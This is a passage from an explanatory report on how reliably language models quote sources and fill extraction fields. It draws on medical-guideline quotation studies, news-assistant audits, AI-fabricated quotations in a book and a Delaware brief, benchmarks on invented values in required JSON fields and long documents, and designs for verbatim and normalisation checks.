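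| Climate triples, Acharya and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evidence passages; 80% and 70% similarity | 7.74% and 6.14% | – | – |
| The same, without tables and figures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Remaining passages; 80% and 70% similarity | 1.44% and 0.63% | – | – |
| Items listed by climate papers' authors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,133 items that occur in the text | – | – | 9.7% |
| Radiology forms, Puttkammer and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | 920 reports; radiologists' judgement | 1.2% | – | – |
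| Lowest-scoring radiology forms | gpt-oss-120B | 100 reports; main error | 4% | 29% | 63% |
| Pathology fields, Ge and Qiu | gpt-6-luna | Records in a batch; exact quotation | 1–2% | – | – |
| Prostate cancer fields, Grothey and colleagues | GPT-4 | 11 fields for each of 340 patients; permitted categories | – | 2–3%, including missed | – |
| Background data from trials, Oami and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 504 values; about 80% correct | 0.2–2.2% | 3.4–5.2% | 2.6–9.1% |
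| Outcome data from trials, Oami and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 208 values; correct numbers | 0.5–1.0% | 0.5–5.3% | 12.5–65.4% |
| Questions about cancer papers, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 answers per model; reviewers' judgement | 0%, including distortions | – | – |

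## How accurate are the quotations that models supply?

A paraphrased diagnosis can be a correct answer, but a paraphrase inside quotation marks is an error even when it keeps the meaning, because readers expect the source's exact words. How reliably a model quotes depends first on whether its input includes the source.

If the prompt includes the source document, the model can copy the words, and software can search the document for the quotation. If a user asks what a politician said about a subject and supplies no text, the model has nothing to copy, so it writes the words that its training makes likely. Those may be the right words for a famous sentence, but for an obscure interview they are more likely to be a plausible remark in the speaker's style. Checking is also harder without a supplied text, because someone first has to find the original, and a failed search doesn't prove that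 the person never said it.

Many products, such as chatbots with web search, can either quote a page they have opened or fill in a sentence from memory, and both look the same to the reader. Even when a model has the text, it can supply words from elsewhere, as GPT-5 may have done when it quoted a sentence that wasn't on the cited page of the court opinion.

### From a claim to full support

The most detailed measurements are of how accurately models quote from supplied text. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested 14 models on 222 questions about four American medical guidelines, on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a section identifier and a short verbatim passage from that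 section after each claim.

The researchers then put each answer through four steps:

1. **Claim:** A program removes the citations and splits the answer into sentences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. **Citation:** The program checks whether each claim has a citation. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. **Verbatim quotation:** The program searches the cited section for the quoted words.
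4. **Full support:** DeepSeek V4 Flash, now acting as a judge, reads the question, the claim and the quotations that passed step 3. It decides whether they support every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradict it.

The judge doesn't see the rest of the guideline, just as a busy nurse might read only the quotation. The final score is the share of all claims that pass every step. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, of which 645 had a verbatim quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 claims, so the score is 244/658 = 37.1%.

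### What counted as verbatim

A quotation could pass step 3 in one of three ways:

- **Exact:** The quotation is identical, character for character, to a stretch of the cited section.
- **Normalised:** The two match after the program has lower-cased both, unified their Unicode forms, quotation marks, dashes and spaces, and removed reference markers, bullets and table markup.
- **Elided:** The quotation contains an ellipsis, and the fragments around it occur in the section in the same order. The program ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

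Unlike fuzzy matching, none of the three uses a similarity threshold.

The elided rule doesn't limit how much text the ellipsis replaces, so it could accept a quotation that joins two real fragments into a false statement. This can't have affected the results much, because elided quotations made up only 7.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's quotations and at most 2.1% of any other model's.

When a quotation fails a check against the source, the model may have invented it, changed a word, or copied a real passage and attached the wrong section identifier.

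### Exact quotations with missing evidence

The table gives results for seven of the 14 models. The second column is a percentage of each model's quotations, and the others are percentages of its claims. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Quotations that passed | Claims with a passing quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
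|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |

All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed, 99.5% as exact matches. Of the 783 from Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% passed as exact matches, 23.9% after normalisation and 0.3% as elided quotations. An exact search would therefore have rejected more than half of Haiku's quotations but hardly any of Opus's. With prompting alone, 11 of the 14 models attached a passing quotation to more than 90% of their claims.

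The three weakest models failed partly because they didn't follow the citation format. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim. When the researchers let a citation cover up to five preceding claims, the share of its claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put quoted evidence into the sentences themselves. Little text remained after the program removed the citations, and only 345 of the model's 792 sentences counted as claims. Its claim figures therefore cover less than half of its sentences.

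Among the stronger models, the accuracy of verbatim quotation does little to distinguish better models from worse ones. Claude Opus 5 quoted slightly more accurately than GPT-5.4, but its quotations fully supported half as many of its claims. Almost all of the difference came from claims that were only partly supported. Of the 645 Opus claims with a passing quotation, the judge found 244 fully supported, 399 partly supported, two unsupported and none contradicted.

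"Partly supported" covers everything from one missing detail to most of the sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four kinds:

- An unsupported addition is a detail that the quotation doesn't contain.
- Strength inflation makes a recommendation firmer, for instance by turning "should" into "must".
- Scope inflation extends a statement to more people, such as from patients with diabetes to all patients.
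- A causal upgrade presents an association as a cause.

Of Opus's 401 shortfalls, 347 were additions, 40 involved strength, nine involved scope and five were causal upgrades. In one case, Opus wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". Its quotation gave the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A nurse could confirm from the quotation that the guideline recommends discussing aspirin, but would have to open the guideline to find out when treatment should start.

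### Was the missing evidence in the guideline?

A detail missing from the quotation may still be in the text the model read. To find out, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim that contained an unsupported addition, along with all the sections the answering model had received. DeepSeek had to copy a passage that stated the missing detail, and the program then checked that the passage was verbatim.

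For Claude Opus 5, this search recovered 316 of 345 claims, which raised its share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. For GPT-5.4, it recovered 92 of 98. So most of the added details probably came from the guidelines, and the models had quoted too little. The search couldn't trace 29 of Opus's additions (about 4% of its claims) or six of GPT-5.4's (1%). These figures are the closest the study comes to a count of invented details, though the search may have missed some that were in the guidelines.

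The recovered totals could also be too high. The program confirmed that each recovered passage was in the source, but the judgment that it filled the gap came only from DeepSeek. The study's human annotators checked the support verdicts, not the recoveries.

### Longer claims and shorter quotations

A long sentence usually makes more points, so its quotations have to support more. Of Claude Opus 5's claims with a passing quotation, 52% had 35 words or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. The table gives the share of those claims that the quotations fully supported.

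| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25–34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |
| All lengths | 37.8% | 76.9% |

Opus does worse than GPT-5.4 in every row, so length can't fully explain the gap. If Opus's claims had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, its overall rate would be about 45%. By this estimate, length accounts for roughly 7 of the 39 points between them.

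The amount of quoted text doesn't explain the rest either. Opus supplied about 285 characters of quotation for an average claim of 242 characters, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 215 for a claim of 181. The ratio of quotation to claim length is practically the same, but Gemini's quotations fully supported almost twice as large a share of its claims. Presumably it matters more whether the model chooses the passage that contains the details it has just written.

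The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", which may have encouraged models to stop quoting before they had covered the whole claim. In a second test, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". Quotations were 27% longer on average, and the final score rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Only GPT-4.1-mini's score fell, because fewer of its claims had a passing quotation. The 37.1% is therefore better read as Opus's result with the original prompt than as a limit on what it can do.

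An extracted field such as a dose contains only one fact, so its quotation should be easier to get right than those for most of these claims. The better results for short claims support this. But GPT-5.4 still left about one in five claims under 25 words without full support. Some of these short claims combined a drug, a dose and a group of patients, so the failure rate for single fields could be considerably lower.

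### How firm the support figures are

Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had called 30 of the pairs fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. One researcher agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.858) and the other on 88.6% (kappa 0.810). Kappa between the two researchers was 0.853, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

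When the annotators disagreed with the judge, they were usually more lenient. Both upheld all 30 verdicts of full support, but thought four or five of the 30 partly supported claims deserved full support. If the judge was equally strict with Claude Opus 5, the model's true score would be about 45% to 47%, not 37.1%. GPT-5.4 would gain less, since it had far fewer partly supported claims. This correction is rough because the 30 partly supported claims that the annotators checked came from several models.

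Other judge models gave different percentages but a similar gap between Opus and GPT-5.4. Among claims with a passing quotation, GPT-5-mini rated 38.9% of Opus's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. Grok 4.3 gave lower figures, 29.6% and 64.1%. The researchers saw no sign that DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own answers, although it served as claim filter, judge and search tool and was also one of the 14 models tested.

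The main results come from one round of answers. In two more rounds with the same settings, Opus scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. Each model's published score is the lowest of its three. The order of the two models is reliable, but the decimal place in either score means little.

GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 guideline subsections, including a factual question, one describing a patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions generated with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for five. The model's questions may still be tidier than the ones nurses type at work.

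Each question also has an answer somewhere in the guidelines, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe as close to a best case for the models. In tests of the search step, DeepSeek V4 Flash found the exact subsection for about 92% of questions, though for the rest a neighbouring section may have contained the same advice. GPT-4o had transcribed the guidelines' tables and figures into text, so a verbatim quotation from a table is faithful to the transcription, and any misreading by GPT-4o would pass every later check.

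None of these scores measures whether a claim is medically correct. A claim may have full support from a source whose advice is outdated, or be right despite a poor quotation.

### Assistants that quote the news

Consumer chatbots have a harder task than the models in the guideline study because they also have to find the article. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, the BBC gave the assistants access to its website, and its journalists reviewed the answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles had altered wording or did not appear in the cited article.

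This rate is a share of quotations, not of answers, and it combines errors in the text with errors in the source cited. A real sentence from a different BBC article would count as absent, just as a real passage with the wrong section identifier would fail in the guideline study. The two tests also do not show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026, because the guideline models received the right text and a detailed prompt about quoting, while the assistants had to search for articles and could choose whether to quote.

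A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed in October 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked on it with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, they put 30 common questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in 14 languages, and asked them to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the assistant. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

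| Significant issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

The 20% figure covers factual mistakes as well as misquotations, and its denominator includes answers without quotations. It is therefore not an error rate for quotations and can't be compared with the BBC's 13%.

The sourcing figure measures something closer to the support problem in the guideline study. It includes answers whose cited source didn't support what they said, but also answers with no source or with unverifiable claims about sources. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Perplexity and Copilot in 15% each. Gemini accounts for much of the 31% average.

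The EBU compared only the BBC's own ratings from the two rounds and found that the share of answers with any significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%. The published examples are easier to judge than these ratings, which depend on each journalist's view of what is significant. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since in the same report they call for more control over how AI companies use their content.

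When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini gave a close but altered version of a line from a satirical radio segment. The speaker had said "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »" ("it wasn't a Nazi hello"). Gemini's version was "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non". It changed the verb to the present tense, restored the "ne" that French speakers often drop, and added "non, non" ("no, no") at the end. The link it gave led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of this.

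The restored "ne" resembles the repairs to spelling and capitals that models make when copying written text. Transcripts of speech are full of dropped words, false starts and loose grammar, so models probably make more such repairs to them than to edited prose. An interviewer who uses a model to pull quotations from a transcript should search the transcript for each one and treat even a small difference in grammar as a failure.

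### Books, newspapers and court filings

Published cases show what harm a false quotation can do, but not how often models produce one. They include only the false quotations that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many others went undetected or how many quotations were correct.

Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, came out in May 2026. Within a week, *The New York Times* reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never said. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and believes that it "fixed" some of the quotations during editing.

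The book went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. By Rosenbaum's account, the editors caught errors that were visible on the page, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read smoothly. Comparing each quotation with a recording or printed source would have checked them more directly than another round of reading. The 26 don't give an error rate, because the book's 400 or so citations are not a count of its quotations, and the author's own list may be incomplete.

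A false quotation can also begin as a summary. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The summary may have been fair, but the quotation marks falsely presented its wording as his.

In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* filed a brief that they had revised with a generative AI tool. The defendants pointed out invented citations and quotations in it, and the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version the next day. The judge found that they had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis" (Will, 2026).

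For example, the corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. Will wrote that *Perconti* does not contain this idea and concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

The court ruled on sanctions on 13 November 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that the lawyer who had signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

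The correction removed the quotation marks, which made the brief harder to check by machine. Software could have searched *Perconti* for the original quotation and found that it wasn't there. The corrected brief contained only a real case name and an ordinary sentence, and a text search would flag neither. Only a person or a judge model checking whether the opinion supported the sentence could still find the error.

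## What should a system return when the wanted value is not written in the document?

A user may want a value that does not appear word for word in the document. The table shows three fields with such values for this made-up note: "Seen 3 Oct 2025. Started metoprolol 25 mg b.i.d. for AFib. Mother had a stroke."

| Field | What the note contains | What to return |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Nothing on the subject | "Not stated" |
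| Visit date in standard form | "3 Oct 2025" | 2025-10-03, with the source text |
| Start date of metoprolol | "Seen 3 Oct 2025" and "Started metoprolol" | 2025-10-03, marked as inferred, with both passages |

A system may invent an allergy if it must always return a value, and it will leave out both dates if it rejects every value that doesn't appear verbatim in the document.

"Not stated" also differs from "none". "No known allergies" suggests that someone asked the patient, but a note that doesn't mention allergies gives no reason to think the patient can safely take penicillin.

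### Why a required field invites an invented answer

If a field is required and software enforces the format, the model can't finish its answer until the field holds a permitted value.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect on 13 models. The inputs were 40 social media posts that showed like and reply counts but no reply text. Each model had to describe people's reactions in three formats: free text, JSON in which every field could be null or "insufficient evidence", and JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the percentage of answers that described the unseen replies.

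| Model | Free text | JSON with a way out | JSON, required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100 | 92–100 | 100 |

In the last column, one required field had to be filled from a fixed list of sentiments, so any answer that followed the format counted as invented. A rate of 100% therefore means that the model always followed the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% because it wrote an explanation in prose every time, which is honest but would crash software that expects JSON.

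Usman concludes that the form itself causes invention. GPT-5.5's results are strong evidence for this, since it almost never described the replies until the fields became required. The open models' results are weaker evidence because those models mostly invented reactions in free text too.

A second test used 20 customer support tickets that had no call transcript. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from the closed list every time, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. Even if "frustrated" is a reasonable inference, software that stores it can't distinguish it from something the customer said.

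Closed lists caused a similar error in SafePassage, where a model had to classify hearings as public or private. It returned "Private" and cited the words "date(s) of hearing" as evidence. Some prompts require an answer even when the document doesn't support one. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a missing required field with the first permitted value if the field has a closed list and no default. If the choices were "current" and "past", a drug of unknown status would be recorded as current.

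### Giving the model a way to leave a field empty

A developer can make a field optional, so the model may leave it out, or nullable, so the field always appears but may contain null. *optional vs null*, by dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, explains that a missing field can mean that nobody asked the question, while null means that somebody asked and the answer is unknown. dottxt recommends requiring only a few core fields and making the rest optional, because requiring every field forces the model to invent values.

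*HUGO-CS* (2026) used a model to build a dataset from articles about cold spray, a metal-coating process. When the model omitted a field, the researchers couldn't tell whether the article lacked the information or the model had overlooked it, so they flagged the article for people to relabel. For some optional steps in the process, the model also recorded whether the step had taken place. If it hadn't, the researchers could safely treat the step's missing settings as empty.

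Two unrelated benchmarks called *ExtractBench* score missing fields differently. Contextual AI's benchmark treats a missing field and an explicit null as separate states. It counts an omission when the model leaves out a field that has a value in the reference, and a hallucination when the model fills a field that should be null. LlamaIndex's benchmark scores a missing field as null, so a model that stops before reaching a blank field still gets credit for that field.

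Developers also need to check that the format permits null. *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an example from the company's documentation in which a temperature unit may be text or null but must also be "F" or "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must meet both conditions, so null is not allowed. The developer should add null, or "not stated", to the list of allowed values.

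A model may not answer null or "insufficient evidence" even when the schema allows it. Usman applied constrained decoding to five open models and allowed one of these answers in the relevant fields. In 200 answers, the models used it 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Prompting was also unreliable. When the fields were required, an instruction not to infer sentiment stopped phi-4 from inventing answers but had no effect on GPT-5.5 and three other models, though each model had only ten trials.

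A system also shouldn't leave a field empty when the document states the value. When Usman supplied the call transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly on all 20 tickets, so their earlier refusals were not due to general caution. Any test of "not stated" answers needs a control like this, where the documents contain the values.

### Court rulings without the wanted amounts

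Developers can also show a model examples whose correct answer is empty, either in the prompt or during training. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, came close to testing this. They extracted disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents. A search program first selected segments of each ruling, but it found the right ones only 81% to 83% of the time, so the language model often had to look for a value that its segment didn't contain.

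The training data had the same problem. In 259 of 1,120 samples, the labelled answer was not in the segment, so training on them would reward the model for producing values that were not in its input. The team removed these samples instead of relabelling them as empty. Accuracy rose by 9.4% even though the training set was smaller.

Vargas and colleagues then used discarded segments to test how often models invent a value when the text contains none. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) improved LLaMA-2 7B by 47.78 percentage points and the larger LLaMA-2 70B by 7.78 points. The 70B model improved less because it had invented few values before fine-tuning.

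The text reports only these gains, while a chart shows the rates. Both gains are whole multiples of 1/90, so the test probably had 90 items, and the 70B gain would then come from seven of them. The segments seem to come from the rulings used for training, which may have helped the fine-tuned models. The study is reasonable evidence that training reduces invention in a weak model, but it does not show what examples with empty answers would add.

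The team also tried to detect wrong extractions from the model's token probabilities. If the tokens of an answer have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the method takes the lowest:

p_min = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The method flags an answer if p_min falls below a threshold. No threshold worked, because some correct extractions had a very low p_min and some wrong ones had a high p_min. High probabilities don't show that the model read the value in the document. If a model writes "30%" with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, then "30%" was a likely continuation, but it might be one in any disability ruling.

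### Absent information in long documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test of how models respond when information is absent. It used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open models. The benchmark, RIKER, generates documents from a database, so the right answers are known in advance. Some questions ask about people or companies that do not appear in any of the documents. Others ask for an optional detail, such as an early termination fee, that a particular document lacks.

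The table gives each model's rate of invented answers across both kinds of question. Each model ran at four settings of temperature, which controls randomness, and the table shows its lowest rate.

| Length of the input | Models | Below 5% | Below 10% | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 2 | 7 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 1 | 5 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 0 | 0 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) |

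The median rate at 32,000 tokens was about 26%. Rates usually rose with longer inputs, most sharply for GLM 4.6, which went from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000. But the zeros in the last row are partly due to some models being unable to accept that much text. Five of the seven models below 10% at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, were not in the 200,000-token test.

Two models that found existing facts about equally well differed greatly in how often they invented answers when the information was absent. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document, and GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% correctly. Llama invented answers to 49.5% of the questions about absent information, while GLM did so for 3.4%. An extraction test in which every field has a value would not reveal this difference.

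Newer models have improved on the 200,000-token result. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) tested 54 model configurations at that length, and 18 of them correctly answered more than 90% of the questions about absent information. Qwen3.5-397B reached 99.7% with reasoning on, and GPT-5.4 reached 99.3% with medium reasoning. Lewis worked with Kamiwaza, the company that developed the benchmark and employs Roig, so this is not an independent replication. The test did not include Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models.

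Reasoning usually helped. At 32,000 tokens, it raised GPT-5.4's score on these questions from 84.1% to 98.4% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 85.6% to 71.6%. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B had the best score of all for finding facts in a single document, 99.7%.

GPT-5.4 scored 99.3% on RIKER, while GPT-5.5 had a 100% invention rate in *PhantomFill*. The main reason for the difference is probably that RIKER accepts "Unknown" as an answer, whereas the required list of sentiments in *PhantomFill* had no equivalent. A good score on questions that allow "Unknown" is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will fill in a form that doesn't.

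### When the value is there in another form

For each item, the prompt that Barrow and colleagues used for SafePassage asks for a normalised value, the exact string from the text and a short passage as proof. If the record also names the conversion rule, a program can repeat the conversion. For the invented note, such a record could look like this:

| Field | Source text | Characters | Rule | Normalised value |
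|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit date | 3 Oct 2025 | 6–15 | Day, month name, year to year-month-day | 2025-10-03 |
| Dose | 25 mg | 37–41 | Milligrams ÷ 1,000 = grams | 0.025 g |
| Frequency | b.i.d. | 43–48 | Abbreviation list: b.i.d. = twice a day | 2 per day |
| Diagnosis | AFib | 54–57 | Abbreviation list, then diagnosis codes | I48.91 |

A program checks the visit date by reading characters 6–15, applying the rule and comparing the result with the model's value. If the model had returned 2025-03-10, the check would have failed.

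Ordinary code can verify any conversion with one right answer:

- dates with a named month
- fixed unit conversions, provided the rule says how to round
- abbreviations and codes in a list that the developer has approved

Code can't determine which date "03/10/2025" means unless the order of day and month is known. "Last Tuesday" can't be converted to a date without the document's date, and "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. For unclear cases, the SafePassage prompt has the model leave the normalised value empty but still return the source text. A person can then decide without searching the document again.

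A code may also be more specific than the text. "AFib" supports only I48.91, the American code for atrial fibrillation of an unspecified type. Returning I48.0, the code for the type that comes and goes, would add an invented detail. A lookup in an approved list would catch this error, because the list would match "AFib" only to I48.91.

A field that accepts only full dates would also push the model to make up a day when the document gives only a month and year. SafePassage requires only the year, so it can store "October 2007" without a day.

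Whether 3 October was the date of the visit and not, say, of a blood test is still a question for a support check.

### When the answer has to be put together

Suppose a second note for the same patient reads "Seen 2 Jan 2026. Stopped metoprolol." A researcher wants to know how long the treatment lasted. The answer is 91 days, but neither note contains the number 91. If the system requires one exact span, the model can leave the field empty or quote "Stopped metoprolol", which is verbatim but doesn't show how long the treatment lasted.

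A better record links the value to all the passages it depends on:

- **Start:** "Seen 3 Oct 2025" and "Started metoprolol", from the first note
- **End:** "Seen 2 Jan 2026" and "Stopped metoprolol", from the second note
- **Calculation:** 2026-01-02 − 2025-10-03 = 91 days
- **Assumption:** the patient took the drug throughout

Code can confirm that each passage exists and repeat the subtraction. A person or a judge model only has to check whether the passages belong together and whether the assumption is acceptable. Marking the value as inferred also lets a cautious user exclude it.

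Table values need linked passages too. A cell containing "12.4" means little without its row label, column heading and unit, which may be in a caption or on an earlier page. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* describes tables in which a system reads every value correctly but attaches some to the wrong column because a heading covers several columns. An exact search for "12.4" would find the value even if it was attached to the wrong column. Returning the cell with its row label, heading and unit lets a reviewer check that they belong together.

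Current systems are poor at pointing to exact evidence on a page. In the same benchmark, the best system had an F1 of 95.6% for values, 84.9% when it also had to give the right page, and 46.4% when it had to draw a box closely matching the value's position. That system is LlamaIndex's own product, so the comparison with competitors calls for some caution, but the company has no obvious reason to understate its score.

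Totals and counts get harder as the number of documents grows. Lewis's test included questions such as the total monthly rent across all leases. Average accuracy on questions that combined several documents fell by about 26% between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, roughly twice as much as on questions about one document. It is safer to have the model extract each rent with its passage and let code add up the rents. The passages still don't show whether the list is complete, so if the model misses a lease, the total will be wrong even though every extracted passage is genuine.

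A "not stated" answer has a similar weakness, because no passage can show that a value is absent. Software can search the document for related words, such as "allergic" or "penicillin", and send any matches to a person. *PARSE* (2025), a system for improving extraction formats, checks separately whether a required value is missing from the input and whether a returned value is present in it.

### The case for and against strict verbatim rules

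A strict rule accepts a value only if it appears in the source exactly as the model returned it. Its main advantage is that a simple program can apply it to every row with very little computation and get the same result each time. It removes invented text such as "warfarin" without needing another model to judge it. It also suits tasks where the wording itself is the answer, such as extracting quotations, contract clauses and serial numbers.

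A system that deletes unverified values can lose correct answers. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) used a model to extract details about each review's methods, then removed values that a second step could not verify in the text. Manual comparison with the original PDFs showed that this step had often deleted correct information that the model had extracted. The losses mainly affected details that a review did not state in one continuous passage, such as eligibility criteria and the number of studies initially found.

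Such deletions also make empty fields misleading. In that corpus, a field could be empty because the check removed a correct value or because the document was the wrong type and never contained one. A researcher who reads every empty field as "not reported" would wrongly conclude that some reviews left out their eligibility criteria.

Requiring a model to attach exact text from the document to every answer may also encourage bad evidence, because the model can choose a real passage that does not support the answer.

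The system should avoid many of the lost answers if it applies the rule only to the source field and allows several passages. If a value still fails, the system should record it as "found but not verified" rather than "not stated".
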